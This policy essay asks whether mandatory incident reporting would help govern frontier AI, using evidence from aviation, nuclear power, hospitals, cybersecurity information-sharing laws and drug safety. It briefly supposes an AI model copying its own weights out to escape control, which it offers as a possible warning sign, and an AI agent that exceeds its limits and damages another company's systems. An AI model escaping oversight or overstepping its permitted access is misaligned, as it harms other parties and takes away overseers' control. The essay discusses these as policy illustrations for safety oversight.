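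The FRONTIER Act would connect reports to limits more directly. It would require reports and also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". An incident report could supply the evidence for such an order. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the bill's Democratic co-author was rewriting it to expand incident reporting. Her Republican co-author had not yet agreed.

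The incidents don't deserve all the credit. In an exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the question combined AI safety with worries about data centres, which many voters oppose for their effects on energy and the environment.

Yudkowsky's predictions have partly held up. Members of Congress now openly propose to ban superintelligence, so the fear of looking foolish is weaker than he expected. But people still disagree about how close the danger is. Mowshowitz wrote in November that AI able to overthrow governments might or might not arrive within a year if trends continued, which is very close to the uncertainty Yudkowsky predicted.

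### What would prove each side wrong

Critics of early reporting should change their minds if, after a few years, mandatory reports have cost developers little, stayed secure, and led other companies to fix dangers those companies had missed. California's first annual summary will count incidents but need not include costs or fixes, so someone would have to collect that information separately. Supporters should reconsider if officials receive thousands of minor reports and cannot name any important fix that resulted.

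Yudkowsky leaves room for surprises, and governments could provide a good one by agreeing in advance on a sign of danger and acting when it appeared. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests one such sign, a model clearly caught copying its own weights out in an attempt to escape. If a developer reported this and governments quickly stopped similar work until they understood the incident, people who say that no warning will be enough would have good reason to reconsider. If the only result were another voluntary accord, that would be strong evidence against the hope that reports lead to binding limits. A catastrophe without any earlier warning would prove the case for limits, but it might then be too late to impose them.

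## Do incident reports reduce accidents? Aviation, nuclear power and hospitals

Airlines, nuclear plants and hospitals have collected incident reports for decades, but it is hard to tell how much reporting itself has reduced accidents. All three industries changed their equipment, training and rules while they were building their reporting systems, and nobody has randomly assigned reporting systems to half of a country's airlines and compared the number of crashes. Researchers can still trace particular reports and see whether anyone acted on them.

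### What happens to a pilot's report

The confidential reporting system that followed the crash of TWA Flight 514 opened in April 1976. NASA runs it, and the FAA pays for it and grants legal protection to people who report (NASA, 2021). Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, dispatchers and mechanics can all file reports.

Suppose a pilot almost turns onto closed pavement because the painted markings are hard to see in the rain. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, which has figures up to December 2023, the pilot files a report online or by post, and two analysts screen it within five working days. NASA recruits them from experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, so they can usually tell a hazard from a complaint. If the report describes a hazard, the analysts can send an alert without names to whoever has the authority to fix it, in this case the airport.

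The analysts also group reports about the same event and choose some for closer study. They may phone the pilot with questions. The pilot's name is on a strip at the top of the form, and NASA returns this strip as proof of filing. The analysts then remove any other identifying details, add the record to a public database and destroy the original, so NASA can no longer give the pilot's name to a court or an employer.

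The FAA's immunity is narrower than people sometimes assume. The agency may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the pilot can prove that they sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

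FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, an older statement of the policy, adds that NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the names still attached. The protection therefore covers honest mistakes that did not cause accidents, which a regulator would otherwise be least likely to hear about.

Pilots and others sent NASA about 400 reports a month in the early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, or about one alert for every 278 reports. Alerts have become rarer relative to the number of reports. NASA's breakdown by subject lists 1,556 alerts for the ten years to 2023, about one for every 600 reports. Airlines' own reporting programmes now send their reports to NASA electronically, so NASA may be getting more reports of the same routine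 problems.

Some alerts led to repairs. In 2023, after an alert about confusing taxiway markings, Los Angeles airport said it would repaint the X on closed pavement, making it larger and moving it closer to the runway. An FAA office learned from another alert that two of its charts gave different directions for the same holding pattern, and arranged to correct them. These repairs help every airline that uses the airport or the charts, whereas United's 1974 reminder reached only its own crews. But NASA has no power to correct problems itself, and nobody knows whether the old X would have caused an accident.

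The number of reports is also a poor guide to how much danger there is. A reference article, *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, warns that people often mistake NASA's reports for valid statistics.

### Why reporting's share of the credit is hard to measure

Aviation also has sources of information that do not depend on people reporting their mistakes, such as flight recorders. Many airlines analyse recorder data from ordinary flights to find unstable landings or collision alarms, and some of this information goes into a national pool called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). Recorders capture events that the crew did not notice or did not want to report. They also cover uneventful flights, so analysts can calculate how often these events occur.

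The other source is independent investigation. The NTSB does not run air traffic control or regulate airlines, as the FAA does, so it can criticise the FAA without criticising itself. NTSB's *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic* (2025) explains that the board does not assign blame, and that nobody may use its accident reports as evidence in a civil suit for damages. However, the board can only recommend changes. After two sightseeing aircraft collided in Alaska in 2019, it asked the FAA to require tour flights in busy areas to carry equipment that shows pilots the positions of nearby aircraft. The FAA replied in November 2024 that its existing requirements were adequate.

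Airline travel became much safer while these systems grew. US passenger airlines had no crash that killed dozens of people between February 2009 and January 2025. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint group of government and industry, credits its work with most of an 83% fall in the risk of death on US commercial flights between 1998 and 2008. The team studied past accidents, chose the safety measures likely to prevent the most deaths and got airlines to adopt them, so it did much more than collect reports.

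During the same decades, engines became more reliable, simulators improved, and airliners got alarms that warn of high ground and other aircraft. The effects of these changes are hard to separate from those of reporting. The crash of Flight 514 led to NASA's reporting system, but it also led the FAA to require ground-proximity alarms in airliners. An airliner that later avoided a mountain might have done so because of the alarm, a corrected chart or better training. Some of the equipment also improved because earlier reports had exposed its faults, so reporting may deserve part of the credit for those improvements.

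Fatal airline crashes are now so rare that even a large improvement in safety is hard to detect. An airline industry that averages one fatal crash every five years will still have none in about 37% of five-year periods, so a new reporting scheme could easily look successful by luck. The best evidence for reporting in aviation is therefore the individual fixes that reports have led to, which show that reporting removes hazards but not how many lives it saves.

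### Two crashes of the 737 MAX

On 28 October 2018, the nose of a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX kept pitching down during a flight in Indonesia. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, software that could lower the nose automatically. With help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, the crew switched off the motor that MCAS controlled and landed safely. They recorded some of the instrument warnings in the aircraft's log but did not mention switching off the motor or the continuous stall warning. The next morning the aircraft took off with a different crew and crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators listed the incomplete log as one of the contributing factors.

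After the crash, Boeing and the FAA knew about the danger. In November the FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault. In December its analysts estimated that, without a repair, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, because it believed that pilots who had been told what to do could handle the fault. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after the same software activated, killing 157 people.

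A fuller report on 28 October might have prevented the first crash, because it would have given mechanics a reason to ground the aircraft. By the second crash, officials had an accident, a known cause and a numerical estimate, but they were too confident that a written reminder would protect people until the repair was ready.

### The collision over the Potomac

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The helicopter was flying along FAA helicopter Route 4, which passed under the approach to one of the runways. Even at the route's 200-foot limit, a helicopter over the eastern riverbank would have been only about 75 feet below a plane landing on that runway. This helicopter was above the limit, and the collision happened at about 278 feet.

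The NTSB soon found that close approaches had been common. Between October 2021 and December 2024, the airport had 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings. On 15,214 occasions, an airliner and a helicopter were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet vertically. Many of these were presumably legal, since controllers often let helicopter pilots keep clear of airliners by sight. But in 85 cases the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically.

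The figures came from several systems, each giving a different impression of the danger. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy (2026) gave Congress the board's analysis of the data in these systems.

| Source | What it counted near the airport | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | Close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes | About 18 a year |
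| Radar data | Helicopters on two routes coming within 500 feet of airliners | 5.6 a month |
| Ground receivers | Cockpit alarms telling pilots to climb or descend to avoid any aircraft | About 15 a month |
| Automated risk detection | Aeroplanes and helicopters within one nautical mile and 400 feet | 390 a month |

The rows should not be added together, because they cover different periods and the systems overlap. Still, someone who read only the pilots' reports would have heard of one or two close calls a month and had little idea how often aircraft passed near each other.

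Controllers in the airport's tower had understood the risk for years, but the FAA's headquarters had not. "The data was there. It wasn't effectively analyzed to see we had this risk," Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said, according to WTOP's *NTSB makes urgent recommendation to partially shut down helicopter route* (2025). After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a working group of controllers proposed moving or closing that part of Route 4. The group made further proposals in later years. Members recalled that senior managers gave them no explanation of why the FAA did not adopt the proposals.

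The group also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart so that pilots would take extra care. The FAA refused because it used that word for places on the ground where aircraft might collide. An FAA order required the agency to review the chart every year, but the agency could not produce a record of any review.

The FAA's automated detection system generated 874 preliminary reports for people to review from the area around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers looked mainly at whether anyone had broken a rule, and classified none of these events as a near midair collision, though pilots and controllers had reported several close calls. A review focused on rule violations was bound to miss a badly designed route, because two crews could follow every rule and still fly dangerously close to each other.

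Many of those who could have reduced the risk knew even less. The Army did not take part in the national data pool and had no programme for analysing its helicopters' flight data. Pilots in the brigade involved filed no hazard reports in the year before the collision. Helicopter crews often did not know they had set off an alarm in an airliner, because the alarm sounds only in aircraft that carry the equipment. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning its aircraft were causing such alarms. Homendy gives no figure for how much this helped, but the change is direct evidence that operators may act once somebody tells them.

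The tower's controllers had a confidential reporting programme and said they felt comfortable using it. They filed 520 reports about the airport between January 2011 and August 2023. But some others in the FAA's air traffic organisation feared retaliation for raising safety problems, so a promise not to punish reporters evidently does not protect them from every manager. One safety specialist would not speak to investigators until her retirement was final, and then described events that should have been reported but were not.

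Controllers also received too many warnings. In the half hour before the collision, the tower's automatic conflict alert was audible during 18 of the controller's radio transmissions. According to research the NTSB cites, an estimated 81–87% of such alerts are a nuisance, and frequent false alarms may make controllers slower to respond to real ones. Unsorted incident reports can have the same effect on their readers.

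The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's decisions first in its probable cause. The FAA placed a helicopter route close to the runway approach, did not regularly review routes and data, failed to act on recommendations, and relied too much on pilots to see and avoid each other. The board also blamed mistakes by the tower and the helicopter crew, and the Army's failure to make pilots aware of altimeter errors. It listed poor data sharing only as a contributing factor. Better sharing would probably have helped the Army and the airlines, but the FAA already had most of the relevant data and a proposed remedy.

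Axios' *D.C. helicopter, jet collision fueled by array of failures, NTSB say* (2026) calls the range of causes "dizzying", which is a good reason not to claim that better reporting alone would have saved the flight. But closing the route would have kept the two aircraft apart whatever else went wrong. The FAA closed that stretch permanently on 14 March 2025, according to FAA (2025). This was 44 days after the collision and more than a decade after the controllers first proposed the closure.

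### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and let cooling water escape. A misleading gauge made the operators think there was too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. After about 20 minutes they realised what was wrong and closed a backup valve. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power and suffered no serious damage.

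In March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in a reactor also made by Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also trusted the gauge and cut back the pumps, but they took more than two hours to close the backup valve, and about half the core melted.

A presidential commission later found that Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, had warned colleagues in February 1978 that an event like the one at Davis-Besse could damage the fuel if it happened at higher power. He wanted the company to tell its customers not to shut off the pumps too soon. His proposal got stuck between two departments, one of which had technical questions about it, and the new instructions never reached Three Mile Island. As at United in 1974, the lesson of a near miss did not reach the people who next faced the same situation.

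Afterwards, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, standardised its event reports. Since 1984 its rules have required a written account of specified events, such as an unplanned shutdown or the failure of a safety system. Operators must also phone the NRC within hours about urgent events. The electricity companies also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. INPO collects reports from every US nuclear plant, works out which lessons apply elsewhere and sends them to the other operators. Its inspection teams, which include staff from rival companies, visit each plant and check whether the operator has acted on those lessons. Operators around the world set up a similar association after Chernobyl.

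INPO cannot fine a company or close a reactor. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explains why companies listen to it anyway. Executives believed that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, so each had a strong interest in how well the others ran their plants. INPO grades plants and shares the grades with the companies' chief executives at a private meeting, where a bad grade is embarrassing. The industry's mutual insurer also considers INPO's assessments, so poor performance can cost a company money.

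The regulator gives this peer pressure more weight. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting the problem fixed. Once the plant was closed and losing money, INPO took its complaints about management to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left in 1988.

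The average US nuclear reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980, but by 2000 a typical reactor had one or none a year. Plants produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s. No US reactor has had a core meltdown since Three Mile Island. Shutdowns are a more useful measure than meltdowns because there were enough of them to show a trend, although they also reflect how reliably a plant makes electricity.

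INPO and compulsory reporting are only two possible explanations for the fall in shutdowns. After Three Mile Island, the NRC also ordered better control rooms, more training and new emergency procedures. Operators gained experience, and engineers fixed early faults in the plants. When many states deregulated electricity in the late 1990s, owners could earn more from each extra day of operation, and large companies with good records bought plants from smaller ones. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that deregulation and consolidation were associated with an increase of about 10% in operating performance. This would explain some of the later improvement, but much of the fall in shutdowns came before deregulation.

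The system could still fail, as it did at Davis-Besse itself. In 2002 workers there found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. Other plants had already reported cracks that could cause such leaks, and the NRC had asked operators to inspect for them by the end of 2001. The owner of Davis-Besse wanted to wait for a planned shutdown, and the NRC allowed it to run the reactor until February 2002. This time the warning reached the plant, but the owner and the regulator treated it as less urgent than it was.

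### Hospitals

Hospitals copied incident reporting partly from aviation and have used it on a huge scale. England's national system received 612,414 reports in the six months to March 2012. Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey (2015), in *How effective are incident reporting systems for improving patient safety?*, cite an estimate that completing the forms took the equivalent of 1,184 full-time staff. They reviewed 43 studies to find out whether reporting made patients safer.

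Eight of the studies compared incident reports with other ways of finding errors, such as reading patients' medical records, but together they gave no strong evidence that reporting worked better. At one English hospital, staff had reported none of the unplanned returns to the operating theatre or unplanned transfers to intensive care that appeared in the medical records. But an Australian study of intensive care found that incident reports identified more preventable problems than the medical records and took less work. The reports also included near misses and equipment faults, which staff may have thought did not belong in a patient's file.

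The other 35 studies looked at what hospitals did with the reports. Many hospitals changed a procedure, trained staff or bought new equipment. Stavropoulou and colleagues found little evidence that these changes made patients safer, or that hospitals had dealt with deeper management problems. But many of the studies never measured the effect on patients, so this doesn't show that reporting does not work.

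Some hospitals did record improvements. One had a second person check medicines before they went out, and errors fell from 9.8 to 6 a year. After a cancer department in Chicago introduced checklists and a pause before radiation treatment, staff treated the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body less often. Johns Hopkins gave staff "good catch" awards for reporting hazards, and the improvements from 25 of the 29 awards were still in place when researchers wrote about them. But the hospital was running other safety projects at the same time, so the researchers could not attribute any change in its safety culture to the awards.

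Studies like these are also weaker when they use the incident reports themselves to measure results. If a hospital introduces a new check and error reports then fall by a third, staff may be making fewer errors, or they may have grown tired of filling in forms. An independent count, such as a review of medical records before and after the change, would help show which.

Reviewers for the US health department's inspector general independently identified cases in which hospital care had harmed patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older people, and then asked the hospitals whether they had known about them. The resulting report, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, estimates that incident reports captured only 14% of these events, although all 189 hospitals in the sample had a reporting system.

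Staff left harmful events unreported mainly because they did not regard them as something to report, rather than because they feared punishment. This was true of 61% of all harmful events, according to HealthExec's *OIG: Only 14% of patient harm events are reported*. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. Staff reported only two of the 18 events that caused death or permanent disability. A safe harbour would not help much with a complication that a nurse considers a normal part of the treatment.

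Hospitals seldom changed their policies even when staff reported an event. Levy (2012), in *Tracking Adverse Events*, notes that hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 reported events and changed a policy after five. If staff report 14% of harmful events and one report in eight leads to a policy change, fewer than 2% of harmful events lead to one. Doubling the number of reports would raise this to 3.5% if managers were just as likely to act on the extra reports. Not every harmful event calls for a policy change, but nearly half of those the inspector general identified in 2008 were preventable.

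Compulsory reporting to outside authorities did no better. In July 2012 HealthExec's *OIG: Adverse events widespread, but hospitals fail to report* described an inspection of hospitals in states with their own reporting systems. About 12% of harmful events met the states' reporting requirements, but hospitals reported only 1%. Most of the unreported events were also missing from the hospitals' internal systems. This is a more serious problem for a legal duty to report than deliberate concealment, because larger fines do not help a hospital report events it has not noticed. A later review, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, found that even events the hospitals knew about seldom reached federal or state officials.

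HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in 2025, found that hospitals had captured about half of the harm events among patients treated in October 2018. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 14%, because it includes events that hospitals found in any way, while the 14% covered only incident reports. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* says that hospitals most often found events by reviewing medical records (54%) or monitoring patients in real time (40%). Hospitals investigated only 17 of the 48 captured events for which the inspector general had enough information.

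Hospital patients in the US did not become obviously much safer between 2008 and 2018. The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) found that 27% of hospitalised Medicare patients were harmed in October 2008. Its later report, *Adverse Events in Hospitals*, found that a quarter were harmed ten years on. These figures cannot isolate the effect of reporting, since patients and treatments also changed, but they do rule out the dramatic improvement that early supporters of reporting hoped to copy from aviation.

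### Who has to act on a report

Carl Macrae, who has studied safety in airlines and hospitals, argued in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016) that health care collects too many incident reports and does too little with them. He thinks hospitals misunderstood the airline reporting systems they copied. Airlines' safety staff use a report mainly as a reason to investigate something surprising, whereas hospital managers often treat the number of reports as an achievement. In his view, reports should uncover new risks, and other methods should measure how common known risks are.

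His diagnosis fits much of the evidence, but it is also harder for hospitals to learn from reports. Two reactors of the same design can fail in almost the same way, and airlines share charts, so one report can lead to one correction that protects everybody. Patients differ much more, and thousands of hospitals organise their work in their own ways. INPO can call the heads of all US nuclear companies into one room, which nobody could do with the heads of hospitals.

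Blood transfusion is an exception that supports this explanation. Britain's transfusion specialists run their own reporting scheme, which linked a dangerous lung reaction to plasma from female donors. From 2003, the country's blood services used plasma mainly from men, and reports of the reaction then fell sharply. The scheme's doctors could recognise the pattern, and a small number of organisations could remove the cause without retraining every hospital's staff.

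Stavropoulou and colleagues similarly conclude that hospital reporting would work better if it had clear criteria for what counts as an incident and if clinical teams ran it as part of a wider safety programme. A team that reads its own reports knows which ones are unusual and can often change its own procedures. But a local team cannot always make the most important changes itself. The controllers in Washington analysed their own near misses and agreed on a remedy, but they still needed permission from managers who did not have to reply.

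INPO handles this better because its inspectors return to ask what a plant did about a lesson. Federal law also requires the transportation secretary to reply to the NTSB's recommendations within 90 days, an advantage the controllers lacked. The secretary can refuse, as the FAA's reply about equipment for tour flights shows, but must do so in writing. If the controllers had been entitled to the same kind of reply, a named official would have had to explain why a route 75 feet below landing aircraft should stay open.

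## What makes organisations report? Evidence from cybersecurity and medicines

A company whose own product caused a problem has reasons not to report it. Governments have tried to change that with legal duties to report, legal protection for those that do, or both, mainly in cybersecurity. Medicines are a useful comparison because drug regulators have collected reports of side effects for decades, and researchers have studied how many side effects go unreported.

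### When silence is cheaper

Suppose a company learns that one of its AI agents has damaged another firm's systems, and nobody outside knows who was responsible. If the company reports the incident, it expects $6 million in legal costs and $3 million in lost business, or $9 million in all. If it says nothing, there is a 20% chance that someone finds out. It would then face the same $9 million plus a penalty for not reporting. A company that cares only about money will report if

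cost of reporting < chance of discovery × (cost of exposure + penalty).

With a $1 million penalty, the expected cost of not reporting is 0.2 × ($9 million + $1 million), or $2 million, so the company does not report. The table shows the results under other rules. The safe harbour removes $5 million of the legal costs, but only for a company that reports.

| Rules | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Choice |
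|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million penalty | $9 million | $2 million | Silence |
| $20 million penalty | $9 million | $5.8 million | Silence |
| $1 million penalty and safe harbour | $4 million | $2 million | Silence |
| $20 million penalty and safe harbour | $4 million | $5.8 million | Report |
| $1 million penalty, safe harbour and a 50% chance of discovery | $4 million | $5 million | Report |

Raising the penalty alone would lead this company to report only if the penalty exceeded $36 million, and improving detection alone would do so only if the chance of discovery exceeded 90%. Legal protection alone would not be enough even if it prevented every lawsuit, because reporting would still cost $3 million in lost business, while staying silent would cost $2 million. But if the whole $9 million cost of reporting were legal costs, a safe harbour that removed $8 million of them would be enough.

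Some companies care about safety for its own sake, and some share information because they want warnings in return. The manager who decides whether to report may also be thinking about their own job. The calculation also assumes that the company has noticed the incident.

### Ten years of legal protection

In 1998 the Clinton administration asked major industries to set up centres where companies could warn one another about cyberattacks, and banks opened one the following year. Companies still worried that sharing could break antitrust or privacy laws, or give someone grounds to sue. Congress tried to remove those worries with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.

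The Act protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators", such as a method of getting past a security control, and "defensive measures", such as a rule that blocks it. According to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), companies that share this information are exempt from antitrust liability for exchanging it and from liability for disclosing personal details related to a threat. The information they share is also exempt from freedom of information requests, and it keeps its trade secret protection and legal privilege. The Act also protects companies that monitor their own systems for attacks. CNA notes that this monitoring might otherwise violate wiretapping rules.

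This protects sharing but does not excuse whatever went wrong beforehand. If a hospital tells others how a gang got into its network, nobody can sue the hospital for sharing the method, but patients may still be able to sue over their stolen records. An AI developer whose agent broke into another company's systems could probably share the agent's technique under the Act. But an account of why the agent exceeded its limits, or why staff dismissed an alarm, fits the Act's definitions much less well.

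The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, credits the Act in *Cybersecurity* (2025) with contributing to information sharing and leading to automated tools that companies did not have before. The law firm Wiley Rein goes further, arguing in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) that the Act enabled a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that attacked US telecommunications networks. That response included sharing information with 80 other countries. Neither document estimates how much companies would have shared without the Act.

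One of those automated tools, Automated Indicator Sharing, provides a rough test. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, has run this free exchange since 2016 to pass warnings between computers in real time. Its legal protection stayed the same from 2017 to 2024, but DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) shows that its use changed.

| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Participants |
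|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.7 million | 188 |
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

The 93% fall between 2020 and 2022 happened largely because one federal agency stopped contributing over unspecified security concerns about moving information out of its own system, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*. CISA also stopped promoting the exchange in May 2022, and the inspector general never found out why. At least one major organisation learned of the exchange only through its own research.

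The recovery also came mostly from one participant, a cybersecurity platform that joined in March 2024 and supplied 89% of that year's public collection and 83% of the collection for federal agencies. The total rose almost tenfold in a year, while the number of participants stayed at about a third of its peak. Legal protection may have been necessary for private companies to take part, but it cannot explain swings this large. The Frontier Model Forum has only six members, so it too could lose much of its information if one of them stopped sharing.

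The number of indicators is also a poor measure of their value. IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) found that information sharing with the agencies was generally timely and adequate, but one Treasury office received information from CISA weeks or months after the attackers had become active. The Commerce Department said many indicators lacked the context needed to tell whether they were still relevant, and the Energy Department said companies were tired of receiving so many. Participants who spoke to the Homeland Security inspector general found the exchange useful, but only ten of the 135 approached replied.

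Some companies also remained afraid to share information. The Justice Department reported that some still thought sharing could raise antitrust problems, nearly ten years after Congress granted an exemption. Others expected trouble with regulators if they cooperated with law enforcement. A safe harbour changes a company's choice only if the company's lawyers trust it. The lawyers may have been right to worry about risks the Act does not cover.

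### A law that keeps expiring

Congress has made the protection harder to trust by renewing it for months at a time. The Act expired during the government shutdown of October 2025, and in November Congress restored it until 30 January 2026. It then lapsed for a few days before President Trump signed a retroactive renewal on 3 February that ran until the end of September. A stopgap spending law later extended it to 11 December.

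These lapses are the closest thing to an experiment in removing a safe harbour. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reports that the first lapse seems to have had little effect on sharing. This suggests companies had other reasons to share, such as habit and the hope of getting something in return. But the lapse was short, and many companies probably expected Congress to restore the law. A company deciding whether to join a new scheme might be more cautious than one that had been sharing for ten years.

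In July, industry groups told House leaders that the Gold Eagle initiative would be "fundamentally at risk" without the protection, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, has blocked a longer renewal because he wants it to address his concerns about free speech.

The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) describes a letter from 35 business associations supporting that provision, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version of the bill. IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits* (2026) reports that Congress had also not agreed on a replacement for the stopgap law at the start of December.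 It was therefore uncertain whether the Act would still be in force two weeks later.

### Laws that compel disclosure

The best evidence that a duty to disclose can reduce harm comes from laws on stolen personal data. California's took effect in 2003, and other states followed in different years, which let researchers compare changes in identity theft between states with and without a law. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) made this comparison using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, and estimated that the laws modestly reduced identity theft.

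This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, because a national change, such as better fraud detection by banks, should affect states with and without the law. But many victims never complain to the commission. A letter about a breach might also make people more likely to notice identity theft and complain, which would hide some of the laws' benefit.

A modest effect is plausible because thieves also get personal details in other ways, such as stealing post. The laws can help by giving companies a reason to avoid embarrassing breaches and by letting customers protect themselves. Customers who learn of a theft can freeze their credit, which stops most lenders from opening accounts in their name. People affected by an AI incident will not always have such a simple remedy.

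Congress created a broader duty in 2022 with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act. It covers sectors such as energy, banking and health care. Under CISA's proposed rule, organisations would have 72 hours to report a serious incident once they reasonably believed it had happened, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. CISA estimated that about 316,000 organisations would have to comply, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

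The 2022 Act combines the duty to report with legal protection for reports. CISA can issue a subpoena to an organisation that it thinks has failed to report. But nobody can use the report itself as evidence in court, and regulators cannot take enforcement action based solely on information from it. In the invented example, this would make staying silent riskier and reporting less risky.

Nobody knows yet whether the combination works. CISA missed the original deadline for the final rule in October 2025 and a later target of September 2026. It sent the rule for White House review on 1 October 2026, and National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) forecasts that it will take effect in early 2027, nearly five years after Congress passed the law. A similar delay for AI would be much more serious, because several generations of models could be released and replaced before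 the first compulsory report.

Companies also complain about having to report the same attack several times. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) found that multiple sectors face requirements that may duplicate each other. CISA's rule would exempt a company from reporting again if it had already reported to another federal agency and that agency had agreed to share the information with CISA.

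### Deadlines set by outsiders

Software companies do not always control when the public learns about flaws in their products, because researchers who report a flaw privately often set a deadline after which they will publish it. The CERT Coordination Center, which handles such reports, normally allows 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days.

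Before these deadlines became common, a company could leave a flaw unrepaired for months and hope that attackers didn't find it. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) compared how quickly companies repaired flaws before and after the flaws became public, and found that disclosure made companies release repairs considerably sooner.

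In the payoff example, a researcher's promise to publish raises the chance of discovery from 20% to nearly 100%. Silence then costs the company almost $10 million and reporting costs $9 million, so reporting is the less expensive choice, even with a small penalty and no safe harbour. A deadline also gives managers a date to plan around.

Researchers sometimes extend a deadline because publishing before a repair is ready can help attackers. A deadline also works only when somebody outside the company knows about the problem. Outside researchers can set one for a jailbreak they discover in a public AI model, but not for an incident that only the developer's staff have seen.

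### Side effects that nobody reports

Drug companies must by law tell regulators about serious side effects they learn of. In the United States, they must do so within 15 days if the effect is also unexpected. But companies depend on doctors and patients to tell them about side effects, and American and British doctors generally have no legal duty to report them.

*Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed studies from several countries that compared official reports with side effects researchers had found in other ways. The great majority of these side effects had gone unreported. Serious reactions were reported somewhat more often, but most of them still went unreported.

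Much of this evidence is about voluntary reporting, so the failure of legal duties doesn't explain all of the under-reporting. But France has required doctors to report serious side effects since the 1980s, and researchers have found that most go unreported there too. Doctors often aren't sure that the drug was responsible, assume that the regulator already knows about the effect, or are too busy. A larger penalty would do little about the first two reasons, just as it would do little about the hospital staff who failed to recognise harmful events.

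Incomplete reporting can still produce a useful warning if the harm is unusual, because even a few cases are surprising. In 1999 the US vaccine reporting system received 15 reports of a rare bowel obstruction in babies who had been given a new rotavirus vaccine. Health officials recommended suspending its use that July, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October after further studies supported the link.

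A common problem is much harder to spot this way. Suppose a drug causes 1,000 extra heart attacks among patients who would have had 10,000 anyway. If doctors report 5% of all heart attacks, the regulator receives 550 reports instead of 500, and it could easily attribute the difference to chance or more diligent reporting. It would need to compare patients who took the drug with similar patients who did not. A regulator trying to find out whether AI agents had made ordinary data losses more common would have the same difficulty.

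Voluntary reporting can also be nearly complete. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that US reporting systems captured 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife, although reporting them is mostly voluntary. A bird strike on an engine is hard to overlook, and pilots are not generally blamed for it. Several groups also report these collisions. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the main database and added details to another 7% that other sources had also reported.

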